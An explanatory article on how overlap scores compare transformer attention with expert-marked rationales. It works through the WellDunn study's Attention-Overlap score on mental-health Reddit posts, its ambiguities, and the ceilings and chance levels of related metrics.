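# Comparing model attention with expert-written explanations: overlap scores and their limits

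## Attention weights and expert rationales: the two things compared

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. In medicine, it might label a pathology report with the cancer site, or a mental health forum post with the part of the writer's life that is under strain. Most current classifiers use transformers, neural networks that process text with an operation called attention. Some researchers check a classifier by computing an overlap score, which measures how many of the words with the highest attention an expert also marked as the reason for the label.

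*WellDunn* (Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues, 2024) sorted posts under four labels: physical, intellectual and vocational, social, and spiritual and emotional. Its definition of the vocational aspect includes managing financial obligations, so an invented post such as "My boss cut my hours again and I can't cover the rent this month" belongs under "intellectual and vocational". Suppose an expert marks "cut my hours" and "can't cover the rent". A model picks the right label, but the four items with the highest attention are a start-of-text marker, "My", "and" and the full stop. The overlap with the expert's marks is zero, even though the model classified the post correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues reported a score of zero for two large language models.

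### Tokens

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a marker that the software adds. The vocabulary has a fixed size, so common words usually stay whole and rare ones are split. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared between English and German.

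Tokenizers often split medical words into more than one token. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) worked with 128,649 cancer pathology reports that averaged 579 words but 1,005 tokens. The passages that specialists had highlighted averaged 13.6 words and 26.9 tokens, about two tokens per word.

Experts mark words but models assign attention to tokens, so a study has to convert one to the other. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, counted every piece of a word as marked if any piece was. The method in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) matches the character positions of a marked passage to the tokens that cover them. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, instead built word scores from tokens by adding up the attention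 that the pieces of a split word received. Adding the weights rather than averaging them can change how words rank. If "antidepressant" splits into three pieces with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, it scores 0.12 by addition and ranks above a short word with a weight of 0.06, but it scores 0.04 by averaging and ranks below that word.

### What an attention weight is

At each position in the text the model holds a vector, a list of numbers standing for the token there. An attention head is a unit that computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani and colleagues defined the head's output as

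Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with d, which would hamper training. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so that every row consists of positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers are the attention weights, which set the share of each token's value in the new vector.

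A worked case with three tokens, "cut my hours", and d = 4: let the query for "hours" be (2, 0, 1, 0), and let the keys be (1, 1, 2, 0) for "cut", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "my" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "hours". The comparisons give 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 leaves 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two-thirds of what the head passes on to the position of "hours" comes from "cut". With suitable queries for the other two tokens, the full matrix is:

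| Position | draws on "cut" | draws on "my" | draws on "hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cut" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| "my" | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| "hours" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Even in one small matrix, the word that gets the most attention depends on how the weights are read. "Cut" has the highest weight in the row for "hours", "hours" has the highest weight in the row for "my", and averaging down the columns gives a tie at 0.44.

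### From many matrices to one score per token

A real model has many such matrices, one for each head in each layer. The base size of BERT, an early and still common transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 matrices. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, puts the number of heads in a model with 70 billion parameters in the thousands. For a post of 100 tokens, BERT base produces 1.44 million weights, but an overlap score needs at most 100 numbers. The transformer's design doesn't determine how to reduce the weights to those numbers, so the researcher has to choose a method.

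The simplest choice is to use only the last layer. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) does this because the last layer is closest to the prediction. The argument is reasonable, but by the last layer each position holds a mixture of the whole text, so a weight on the position of "rent" is partly a weight on other words. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), the rows of BERT's matrices also become nearly alike in the last layer, though they vary widely in the early ones.

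Most studies also average over heads, which is convenient but gives equal weight to heads that do quite different things. Clark and colleagues found one BERT head in which the object of a verb attends most to that verb 87% of the time, and four heads that put more than half their attention on the previous token, whatever it is.

A further choice is to read a single row. BERT adds a classification token at the start of every text, and the classifier takes its prediction from the final vector at that position, so the row for that token is the natural one to use. It can be a flat one. In BERT before any training on a specific task, Clark and colleagues measured a spread in that row, in the last layer, equivalent to even attention over roughly 49 tokens. When weights are that even, small differences decide which four come out on top. One can also read the column instead, meaning how much each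 token attends to the classification token. Mihaila trained small networks to predict human marks from one direction or the other. On film reviews the row did much better, with an F1 score of 0.40 against 0.27, while on hate speech the column came out slightly ahead, at 0.50 against 0.48. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the marked tokens without highlighting others.)

The fourth common choice, attention rollout, tries to trace attention back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it. Their procedure runs as follows:

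1. Average the matrices of each layer over its heads.
2. Mix each average half and half with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This stands for the fact that a transformer layer adds its result to the old vector and does not replace it.
3. Multiply the matrices of successive layers together.
4. Read off the row of interest, usually that of the classification token.

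If "cut my hours" passed through two layers with the matrix above, the rollout row for "hours" would be 0.45, 0.08 and 0.47. "Hours" would then have slightly more weight than "cut", which had the largest weight by a wide margin in the raw row.

How much rollout improves on raw attention, if at all, depends on the model and the test. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each token in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention correlated with these effects at 0.29 and rollout at 0.71. They also compared both methods with gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token) on a compact version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. There the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. In *Token-weighted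 Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to weight tokens during the training of a 32-layer model, rollout gave worse results than the last layer alone. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as an approximation, not an account of how the model's internal vectors actually change.

Mihaila's comparison shows how the choice can affect an overlap score. Both attention methods below used the same BERT classifiers and human marks, and highlighted the same number of tokens per text. The figures are F1 scores.

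| Method | Film reviews | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, averaged over heads | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Random marking | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The choice of rule for reading attention hardly mattered on two tasks. On film reviews, changing the rule while keeping the same model lowered the overlap score from somewhat above the score for random marking to half the score for random marking. An overlap score therefore depends on both the model and the rule, and readers can't interpret it unless the study reports the rule.

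### Other kinds of attention, other kinds of model

Some medical classifiers have a single attention layer built for the task, so their attention does not need to be reduced to one list of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, used this design to predict diabetes and types of anemia from hospital discharge summaries. A recurrent network reads the text in sequence, the attention layer assigns one weight to each position, and the prediction comes from the weighted sum. An overlap score can use these weights directly. Other systems put a layer of this type on top of a pretrained transformer. PLM-ICD, a diagnosis-coding program discussed in *MDACE* (2023), has "label-aware" attention, with separate weights over the text for each code. The self-attention inside a pretrained transformer, by contrast, is used in every intermediate step of the computation and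 is learned mostly before the model is trained on the medical task. Applying results about one kind of attention to the other therefore requires an argument.

Transformers divide into encoders and decoders. In an encoder such as BERT, each token can draw on all the others, before and after it. In a decoder, the type behind LLaMA, GPT and most text generators, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The software enforces this with a mask, which sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax so that their weights become zero. With the mask, the three rows for "cut my hours" become (1, 0, 0), (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and the column averages are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. "Hours", which tied for first in the encoder, is now last, although the queries and keys are the same.

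Column totals are biased toward early tokens because every row can attend to the first token but only one can attend to the last. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and advised researchers to correct for it before applying rollout to a decoder. One simple correction is to divide each column's total by the number of rows that can attend to the token, which yields 0.80, 0.18 and 0.24 and puts "hours" back ahead of "my". Another is to use only the final token's row, since it alone covers the whole text. A study that applies a rule made for encoders to a decoder without changing it will partly measure token position.

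Encoders are still used in practice. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) cites 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025, and Metzner and colleagues chose an encoder for their pathology reports partly because it takes little compute to train and its internals are easy to access.

### Expert rationales

An expert rationale is whatever an expert marks or writes to justify a label, and it takes two main forms. An extractive rationale consists of words copied from the text, like "cut my hours" in the invented post. A free-text rationale is in the expert's own words, for instance "reduced work has left the writer short of money". *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives an example of what free text can add. In one sentence a dog is running on a track, in another it is running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". The free-text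 explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains that knowledge, so no highlighting could express it.

Only an extractive rationale can be used directly in an overlap score. Attention can fall on "rent" or "hours", but not on "money" if the post never uses the word. A researcher who has only free-text rationales must first match them to passages in the text, which introduces errors.

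Papers in this field use the term "natural language explanation" in different ways. Wiegreffe and Marasović list it as a name for free text and note that it is overloaded. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, apply it to both free text and highlighted passages. Mohammadi and colleagues use it for passages that experts highlighted in posts, so a reader who took the term literally would wrongly expect explanations written by the experts.

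### Plausibility, faithfulness and the medical worry

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Researchers often measure it by the explanation's overlap with expert rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Expert rationales cannot measure faithfulness, because experts write them from their understanding of the text, without knowing what the model computed.

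Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program reached that prediction. The judge would be better off with no explanation. The same can happen with the invented post. If a model chose "intellectual and vocational" because of "boss" alone while its attention rested on "cut my hours", the highlighted words would satisfy the expert but misrepresent how the model made its choice.

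In medicine, it is particularly important to check what a correct label is based on, because a model may have relied on the wrong cue. The pathology reports that Metzner and colleagues used contain institutional details and patient history alongside the diagnosis, and the specialists' highlights cover only about 4% of the words. A classifier could learn that reports from a certain clinic usually concern breast cancer and do well on test reports from the same clinic. It would then fail on a patient referred there for something else, or at a hospital whose name it had never seen. Accuracy on the original test set would not reveal the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues raised this concern when they wrote that models might be "right for the wrong reasons". Comparing attention with an expert's highlights could reveal such a cue, but only if attention shows what the model used, which researchers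 have disputed since at least 2019.

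## The WellDunn study and its score of 0.0

Mohammadi and colleagues knew about this dispute but treated attention as an explanation anyway, because earlier studies had argued over attention without expert explanations to check it against. By 2024, such explanations existed for a dataset of posts about mental health, so they could make the comparison directly. They published the results that November at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks. The name WellDunn refers to Halbert Dunn, an American physician who argued in 1959 that wellness is more than the absence of disease.

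### The posts and the marked words

The dataset consists of 3,092 English-language Reddit posts that Garg (2023), in *WellXplain*, released with a label and a marked rationale for each. The posts come from the forums r/depression and r/suicidewatch, according to Liyanage, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Reddit Posts to Determine Wellness Dimensions impacting Mental Health*. The social label is the most common, with 1,139 posts. There are 740 physical posts, 621 spiritual and emotional ones, and 592 intellectual and vocational ones. (Garg's own table has 750 physical posts, but the four classes would then add up to 3,102.)

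Garg counted 72,813 words and 3,376 sentences in the posts, or about 24 words per post, so at least nine posts in ten are a single sentence. The rationales average about four and a half words overall, and between 3.5 and 5.5 depending on the label. In the post "I'm a 23 year old unemployed woman still living with my mom", which is labeled intellectual and vocational, the rationale is "unemployed woman". In a post labeled spiritual and emotional, it is "worthless".

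Each post has only one label, even if the writer mentions several kinds of trouble. Under the guidelines, annotators had to find the main concern and mark the words that express it. One of Garg's examples is a post that mentions a former partner, stress at work and the death of a baby son. The right label is social, because the writer presents the death as the greatest loss. A model with its highest attention on "work" would have picked out a real problem in the writer's life, but the word would count as a miss in an overlap score.

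Three postgraduate students marked the rationales that Mohammadi and colleagues describe as expert explanations. A senior clinical psychologist, a rehabilitation counselor and a researcher in language processing wrote the guidelines and trained the students in three sessions of 40 posts each. The students then labeled every post independently, and the label that at least two of them chose became final, subject to a check by a clinical psychologist. The students' agreement on labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

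For the rationales, by contrast, the three students chose the words jointly, so there are no independent markings to compare. The three experts then voted "agree" or "disagree" on each rationale, and the kappa for those votes was 0.87. This kappa measures how consistently the experts judged words that the students had chosen, and agreeing to reject a rationale would raise it as much as agreeing to accept one. Liyanage and colleagues give the same figure as the agreement on "the selection of explanatory text spans", which could lead a reader to think that several experts had separately marked nearly the same words.

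### Models and loss functions

Mohammadi and colleagues trained a range of smaller transformers on these posts, including RoBERTa (a version of BERT with a longer and improved training procedure) and several models that other researchers had already trained on mental health text. They also tested two large language models with public weights, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model and MedAlpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted to medicine. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than RoBERTa at classification, and their overlap scores couldn't be calculated because OpenAI doesn't release their attention weights. The researchers also tested classification on a second dataset, MultiWD, which allows several labels per post, but they used WellXplain for the comparison with rationales.

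WellDunn trained the smaller models with two loss functions, which are quantities that training is meant to reduce. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy. In its simplest form it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. If p is 0.4, the loss is 0.92.

The other was gambler's loss, which lets a model express doubt. The model has one extra output, for abstaining, and the probability it puts there earns partial credit whatever the right label turns out to be. The standard form is

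loss = −log(p + a / o)

Here a is the probability the model assigns to abstaining, and o is a payoff that the researcher sets, larger than 1 and smaller than the number of labels. With p = 0.4, a = 0.3 and o = 2, the loss is −log(0.55), or 0.60. The name comes from betting on a horse race in which the gambler may hold back part of the stake. With a payoff of 2, a model does best to abstain completely when no label has more than a 50% chance of being right.

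A classifier for medical use should be able to abstain so that a clinician can look at the uncertain cases. Mohammadi and colleagues used the loss to test whether their results held when training took confidence into account, and classification got significantly worse.

### The AO score

The Attention-Overlap score, or AO score, is a simple fraction:

AO = O / T

T is the number of posts, and O is the number in which the four tokens with the highest attention overlap the rationale by at least 50%. Each post therefore counts fully or not at all, and a model whose top four tokens included one marked word in every post could still score zero.

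The test set had 618 posts, a fifth of the dataset. If T is that number, the scores correspond to the following counts.

| Models | Training loss | AO score | Posts that met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, lowest to highest | Cross-entropy | 0.00 to 0.26 | 3 or fewer, up to about 161 |
| Smaller models, lowest to highest | Gambler's loss | 0.05 to 0.28 | about 31 to 173 |
| RoBERTa | Cross-entropy | 0.00 | 3 or fewer |
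| LLaMA and MedAlpaca | – | 0 | none or almost none |

Even the best model met the rule in little more than a quarter of posts. The results for LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which the abstract calls "a dismal 0.0", drew the most notice. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model, also scored 0.00 with cross-entropy, so a zero score isn't limited to large language models. A model's score can also change with the loss function, since none of the smaller models scored below 0.05 with gambler's loss.

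RoBERTa was still a good classifier, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.80. This coefficient compares predicted and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and it is harder to inflate than accuracy when some labels are much more common than others. With four labels of roughly these sizes, 0.80 corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%. Other results on the same dataset are lower. Garg reported 75% for RoBERTa, averaged over ten splits of the data, and Liyanage and colleagues reported 63% for BERT on a test set of 180 posts with equal numbers from each class. Different test sets and training settings may explain much of the gap, but it is too large to treat "RoBERTa on WellXplain" as a single, well-established classifier.

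Garg had already compared models with these rationales using a different method. *WellXplain* contains a formula for the share of rationale words whose attention exceeds a threshold, but Garg's published results came from LIME. This method removes words from a text at random and estimates each word's importance from how the prediction changes. On 100 randomly chosen posts, the words LIME selected for the seven BERT-type models matched the rationales with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.49.

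RoBERTa had the lowest of those F1 scores but the highest recall. On average, the LIME words included 85% of the rationale, but only 32% of them belonged to it. By those averages, LIME highlighted roughly 12 words per post, about half of a typical one. A random half would have contained about 50% of the rationale, so the match was well above chance. Garg's RoBERTa was trained separately from the one in WellDunn, and 100 posts is a small sample. Still, it appears that a RoBERTa classifier for these posts can be quite sensitive to the words the students marked, which one would hardly expect from the AO score of 0.00.

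### The rank of the attention matrix

Mohammadi and colleagues added a second measure, the rank of the attention matrix. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. If all tokens distribute their attention identically, the rows are the same and the rank is 1. If each token attends only to itself, the rank equals the number of tokens. They compared each model's rank with the mean length of a rationale, which they reported as 25.

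It is hard to see what this comparison could establish, because the rank of an attention matrix contains no information about which tokens receive the attention. Reordering the columns changes which tokens receive it but doesn't change the rank. In the invented post about the rent, for example, the rank is 1 if every token puts all its attention on "rent", which the expert marked. It is also 1 if every token puts all its attention on the full stop, which the expert would never mark.

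The measure has a further problem for decoders such as LLaMA and MedAlpaca. The mask sets every weight above the diagonal to zero, and the softmax makes every weight on the diagonal positive, so the matrix always has full rank. Its exact rank is therefore the number of tokens in the post, whatever the model has learned. Software treats very small contributions as zero, which can produce a lower figure, but that figure depends on the cutoff.

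The ranks reported for RoBERTa, 91 and 137, are also hard to reconcile with the set-up. Most of the models had an input limit of 64 tokens, and a 64-by-64 matrix has a rank of at most 64. Stacking the matrices of several heads side by side wouldn't explain the higher values, since a matrix's rank can't exceed its smaller dimension. RoBERTa would have needed an input of at least 137 tokens. That is several times the length of a typical post, which would reach it only if the software added filler tokens.

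The benchmark of 25 is also doubtful, so the rank results are best set aside. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average of 112 words per post, but Garg's totals give 24 words per post and about 4.5 per rationale. The larger figures look like character counts. Dividing 112 by 24 gives 4.7 characters per word, and dividing 25 by 4.5 gives 5.6, both about right for informal English, counting spaces. If so, the study compared a number of rows, each standing for a token, with a number of characters.

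### What Mohammadi and colleagues concluded

Mohammadi and colleagues took high classification scores together with low AO scores as a sign that the models were making correct predictions for the wrong reasons. RoBERTa is their clearest case, with a correlation of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.00. They also concluded that most mental health models are built without regard to knowledge of the field and with too little emphasis on explanations. They argue that a model for clinical use should both predict well and give explanations that correspond to clinical judgment.

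The last point is sensible, and few earlier studies of mental health classifiers had tried to measure that correspondence. The argument for reading attention as the explanation is weaker, because the dispute over attention was about faithfulness, and rationales only add a way to measure plausibility. Researchers who have rationales still need to show that attention is faithful.

### What the paper leaves unsettled

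The paper doesn't specify which layers and heads the attention scores came from. Mihaila's results on film reviews showed how much such a choice can matter for BERT, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides evidence from newer open models. It compares three ways of reducing the weights to one score per token: averaging them, taking the largest, and attention rollout. The choice of method made far more difference than the choice of model. When two different models used averaging, the scores of one explained 75% to 98% of the variation in the scores of the other, but between averaging and rollout the share was at most 5.4%. Two researchers could therefore follow the published description correctly and still compute AO scores for the same RoBERTa classifier from almost unrelated rankings of the tokens.

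*PRiME* (2025) reports a related result from testing MentaLLaMA-7B, a LLaMA model adapted to mental health, on three tasks. Full stops and the tokens just before each position received high attention. *PRiME* attributes the high weights on full stops mainly to the softmax, which must distribute all its weight even when no token is a good match. It also suggests that averaging over heads and then adding up the layers may have contributed to the results. The models and texts are similar to those in WellDunn, so a similar effect may explain the zeros for LLaMA and MedAlpaca, but this remains a guess as long as the rule behind those scores is unknown.

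The 50% threshold is also ambiguous. It could mean that two of the four tokens must belong to the rationale, or that the four tokens must cover half of the rationale. In the invented post, the expert marked seven words, "cut my hours" and "can't cover the rent". If the four highest tokens are "hours", "rent", "and" and the full stop, the post meets the threshold under the first reading, because two of the four tokens match, but not under the second, because they cover only two of the seven words.

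With the real rationales, either reading can make success impossible for some posts. If two of the four tokens must match, a post whose rationale is the single word "worthless" can't count unless the tokenizer splits that word. If the tokens must cover half the rationale, four tokens can't cover enough of a long one. One rationale in Garg's examples has twelve words, from "both parents dead" to "my brother abandoned me", and four tokens can cover at most a third of it. The reading therefore affects the AO score's maximum as well as its chance level, and without knowing which reading is correct, we can't say how far 0.26 is below a perfect result.

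The 64-token input limit can't account for a score near zero on 618 posts. Posts average 24 words, so most fit within the limit. The longest post in the dataset has 231 words, so truncation must have affected some rationales, since attention can't fall on words the model never received. The limit would matter more if posts really averaged 112 words, because it would then cut off about half of a typical post, along with many of the marked words.

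Sampling error can't account for it either. If a model truly met the rule in 2% of posts, the chance of finding three or fewer in a sample of 618 would be well under 1%. The best results under the two losses, 0.26 and 0.28, are not clearly different, because with 618 posts the margin of error on a score of 0.26 is about 0.035 in either direction. Mohammadi and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds (starting points for training) but did not report how much the scores varied between runs, so it is unclear whether RoBERTa's 0.00 was stable or whether another run would have scored closer to the other models.

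The headline result about "large language models" comes from two models, LLaMA with 3 billion parameters and MedAlpaca with 7 billion. Both date from 2023, were small for large language models even then, and are several generations behind the models in use in late 2026. They also belong to one family, so they can't represent the whole class. The zeros apply only to these two models, under an unspecified attention rule.

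### Code and later work

The code could settle much of this. Palit, one of the study's six authors, lists an official WellDunn repository on GitHub, written as a Jupyter notebook. Anyone who reruns it should record the layers, the heads and the exact test for 50%, and check how the program matches tokens to words. The tokenizers of RoBERTa and LLaMA add a special character to tokens that follow a space, but BERT's does not. A program that compared those tokens with the expert's words letter by letter would find almost no matches, and the score would be zero whichever words the model attended to. The smaller models all scored above zero under gambler's loss, which is evidence against such an error in their case. The error is still possible for LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which may have needed separate code.

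No replication of the AO scores appears to have been published by December 2026. *Holistix* (2025), a later dataset of mental health narratives labeled by wellness dimension, cites the study and includes its own marked passages. It pairs these passages with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method such as LIME computes after the model has made its prediction.

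## How overlap is scored, and what chance would give

The AO score treats each post as a pass or a fail. Other researchers count tokens, match whole passages or judge the full ranking, and these measures can give a single text any score from 0 to 1. Each measure has a chance level and a ceiling that depends on the number of highlighted tokens and the length of the rationale. Without knowing the chance level and the ceiling, a reader can't tell whether an AO score of 0.26 is good or bad.

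### Counting tokens

Another invented post reads, "I lost my job in March and now the bills mount while I sit at home all day long." It has 20 tokens if each word is one token and the full stop is another. The expert marks five of them, "lost my job" and "bills mount". The four tokens with the highest attention are, in order, the full stop, "job", the opening "I" and "bills". Two of these four, "job" and "bills", are among the tokens the expert marked.

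Let k be the number of highlighted tokens (4), m the number of marked tokens (5) and x the number of hits (2). Four common measures use only these numbers:

- Precision is x/k, the share of highlighted tokens that the expert marked. Here it is 0.50.
- Recall is x/m, the share of marked tokens that the highlights include. Here it is 0.40.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2x/(k + m). Here it is 4/9, or 0.44.
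- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the hits by all the tokens that are highlighted, marked or both, so it is x/(k + m − x). Here it is 2/7, or 0.29.

F1 and IoU always rank the results for one text in the same order, because IoU equals F1/(2 − F1). IoU is lower than F1 unless the overlap is perfect or zero, so an IoU of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.44 can describe the same result.

Much of the field uses measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that put seven datasets with human rationales into one format. *ERASER* borrowed IoU from computer vision, where it compares a predicted box around an object with the true one. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues hoped that others would improve on their measures, which they didn't present as the best possible.

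### Matching passages

Experts usually mark phrases, so some measures compare whole spans (unbroken runs of tokens). DeYoung and colleagues thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh, since one extra token would prevent a match even if it didn't change the meaning. They count a highlighted span as a match if its IoU with an expert-marked span is more than 0.5, and they compute an F1 score from the matches.

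In the example, the four highlighted tokens are not adjacent, so each is a separate span. "Job" has an IoU of 1/3 with "lost my job", and "bills" has an IoU of 1/2 with "bills mount". Neither is more than 0.5, so the span-level F1 is 0, although the token-level F1 is 0.44. If the rule were "at least 0.5", "bills" would match, and the span-level scores would be 1/4 for precision, 1/2 for recall and 0.33 for F1.

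DeYoung and colleagues found a similar gap in real results on film reviews. A model that had learned to select words without seeing any rationales had a token-level F1 of 0.32 and a span-level F1 of 0.01. Attention often picks out scattered tokens, so a span-level score can be close to zero even when annotators marked many of those tokens.

Span recall, the share of marked spans with at least one highlighted token, is more lenient. In the example it is 1.0, because the highlights include "job" from one span and "bills" from the other. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with cover, the share of tokens highlighted in a span that has at least one highlighted token. Cover is 1/3 for "lost my job" and 1/2 for "bills mount".

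Hospital records often repeat a diagnosis, so a model may highlight the second mention when the coder marked the first. *MDACE* reports scores with and without counting such highlights as matches. The table gives its F1 scores for one model's attention under both rules, using the same highlights.

| What counts as a match | Same place in the text | Same words anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.36 | 0.48 |
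| Exact spans | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The scoring rule alone nearly doubles the result, from 0.25 to 0.48. But a rule that ignores position may count a match that has the wrong meaning. *MDACE* gives the example of "hr", which can stand for "hour" or "heart rate".

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) argue that F1 and IoU are useful for benchmarks, but that a medical coder can't tell from them how close a highlight is to the evidence. A coder may only need help finding the right sentence, so they sort results into five categories. An "exact match" has the same tokens as the marked evidence. In a "proximate match", every marked span contains a highlighted token and any stray highlights are within ten tokens of the evidence. A "partial match" has some overlap but fails that test. "No match" means the highlights don't overlap the evidence, and "empty" means no token scored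 high enough to be highlighted. Their best model found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, though few of the matches were exact.

The ten-token window makes sense for records of around 2,000 words. But the invented post is so short that nearly every token is within ten tokens of the evidence. The full stop and the opening "I" would both fall within the window, so the result would be a proximate match.

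### Rankings and thresholds

Attention gives every token a score, so a researcher has to decide how many tokens to highlight. One option is to highlight a fixed number, k. Precision at k and recall at k are the precision and recall for the k highest-scoring tokens. At k = 4, the example gives a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.40, as before. At k = 5, which Edin and colleagues used, both are 0.40 if the fifth token is unmarked.

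Another option is to highlight every token whose score is above a threshold. *MDACE* and Edin and colleagues both chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of marked records. This is legitimate, but it uses the expert's marks to decide how much to highlight. The AO score can't benefit from such tuning because it always takes four tokens, however many words the expert marked.

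The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, avoids the choice of a single threshold. It summarizes precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each marked token. Suppose the other three marked tokens in the example rank seventh ("lost"), tenth ("mount") and sixteenth ("my"). The precisions are then 1/2, 2/4, 3/7, 4/10 and 5/16, and their average is 0.43.

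The AO score is a thresholded hit rate, the share of texts that pass a test. The score discards much of the information in the hit counts. Suppose one model hits one marked token in every post, while another hits two in half the posts and none in the rest. Precision over the four tokens averages 0.25 for both models. If the test requires two hits, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.5.

WellDunn's 50% rule is ambiguous. The invented post passes if the rule refers to 50% of the four highlighted tokens, but fails if it refers to 50% of the tokens marked in the rationale, because the highlights cover only 40% of those.

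### ERASER's measures of faithfulness

The measures so far concern plausibility, but ERASER also includes two measures of faithfulness, which don't use the expert's marks. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its label when the highlighted tokens are deleted. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted tokens remain. Suppose a model gives the label a probability of 0.90 from the full post, 0.70 without the four highlighted tokens, and 0.60 from those four tokens alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.20 and sufficiency is 0.30. A faithful set of highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

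For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average these drops over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Other papers define the terms differently. Metzner and colleagues, for example, calculate sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, so a drop of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.70, and higher scores are better. A reader who missed this difference would draw the opposite conclusion when comparing the two papers.

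### Ceilings

The number of hits can't exceed k or m, whichever is smaller. With four highlights and five marked tokens, the highest possible recall and IoU are therefore both 0.80, and the highest F1 is 0.89. If the rationale had 25 tokens, four highlights that were all hits would have a recall and IoU of only 0.16 and an F1 of 0.28.

If the AO score requires the four tokens to cover half the rationale, no post with more than eight marked tokens can pass. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average rationale of 25 words, so most posts could not pass unless a few very long rationales raised the average. Yet their best model passed more than a quarter of posts. This is another reason to think that either the 25 is a count of characters or the 50% is a share of the four tokens.

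The highest possible score matters just as much in long documents. In the pathology study, Metzner and colleagues highlighted the words in the top 10%, 5% or 2% of attention and calculated the share of them that lay inside the specialists' rationales. They call this "rationale coverage", but it is a form of precision. Test reports averaged 549 words, so the top 10% is about 55 words. The mean rationale had 12.7 words. Even if the highlights included the whole rationale, the score for a report with these average lengths would be 12.7/55, or 0.23.

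The ceiling for the average over all reports may be somewhat higher than 0.23, because short reports often have a larger share of marked words. The mean share was 3.8%, which limits the average score at the 10% threshold to 0.38. With either ceiling, a score of 0.20 would be more than half of the maximum, though it looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 2% threshold, only about 11 words are highlighted, so a report with a rationale of average length could score 1.0. Scores at different thresholds therefore can't be compared without their ceilings.

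### Chance levels

Suppose someone picked k tokens at random from a text of N tokens, of which m are marked. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of exactly x hits:

P(x) = C(m, x) × C(N − m, k − x) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula divides the number of selections that contain x marked and k − x unmarked tokens by the total number of possible selections.

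There are 4,845 ways to choose four tokens from the invented post. Of these, 1,365 contain no marked token and 2,275 contain exactly one. The other 1,205 contain at least two, so a random choice would score at least as high as the model about 25% of the time.

For random picks, expected precision is m/N regardless of the number of highlights, and expected recall is k/N regardless of the length of the rationale. For the example, the next table gives the model's result, the highest possible score with four highlights (for AUPRC, with the best possible ranking) and the chance level. In the last two rows, the chance level is the probability of passing.

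| Measure | Model | Ceiling | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Span recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| AUPRC | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
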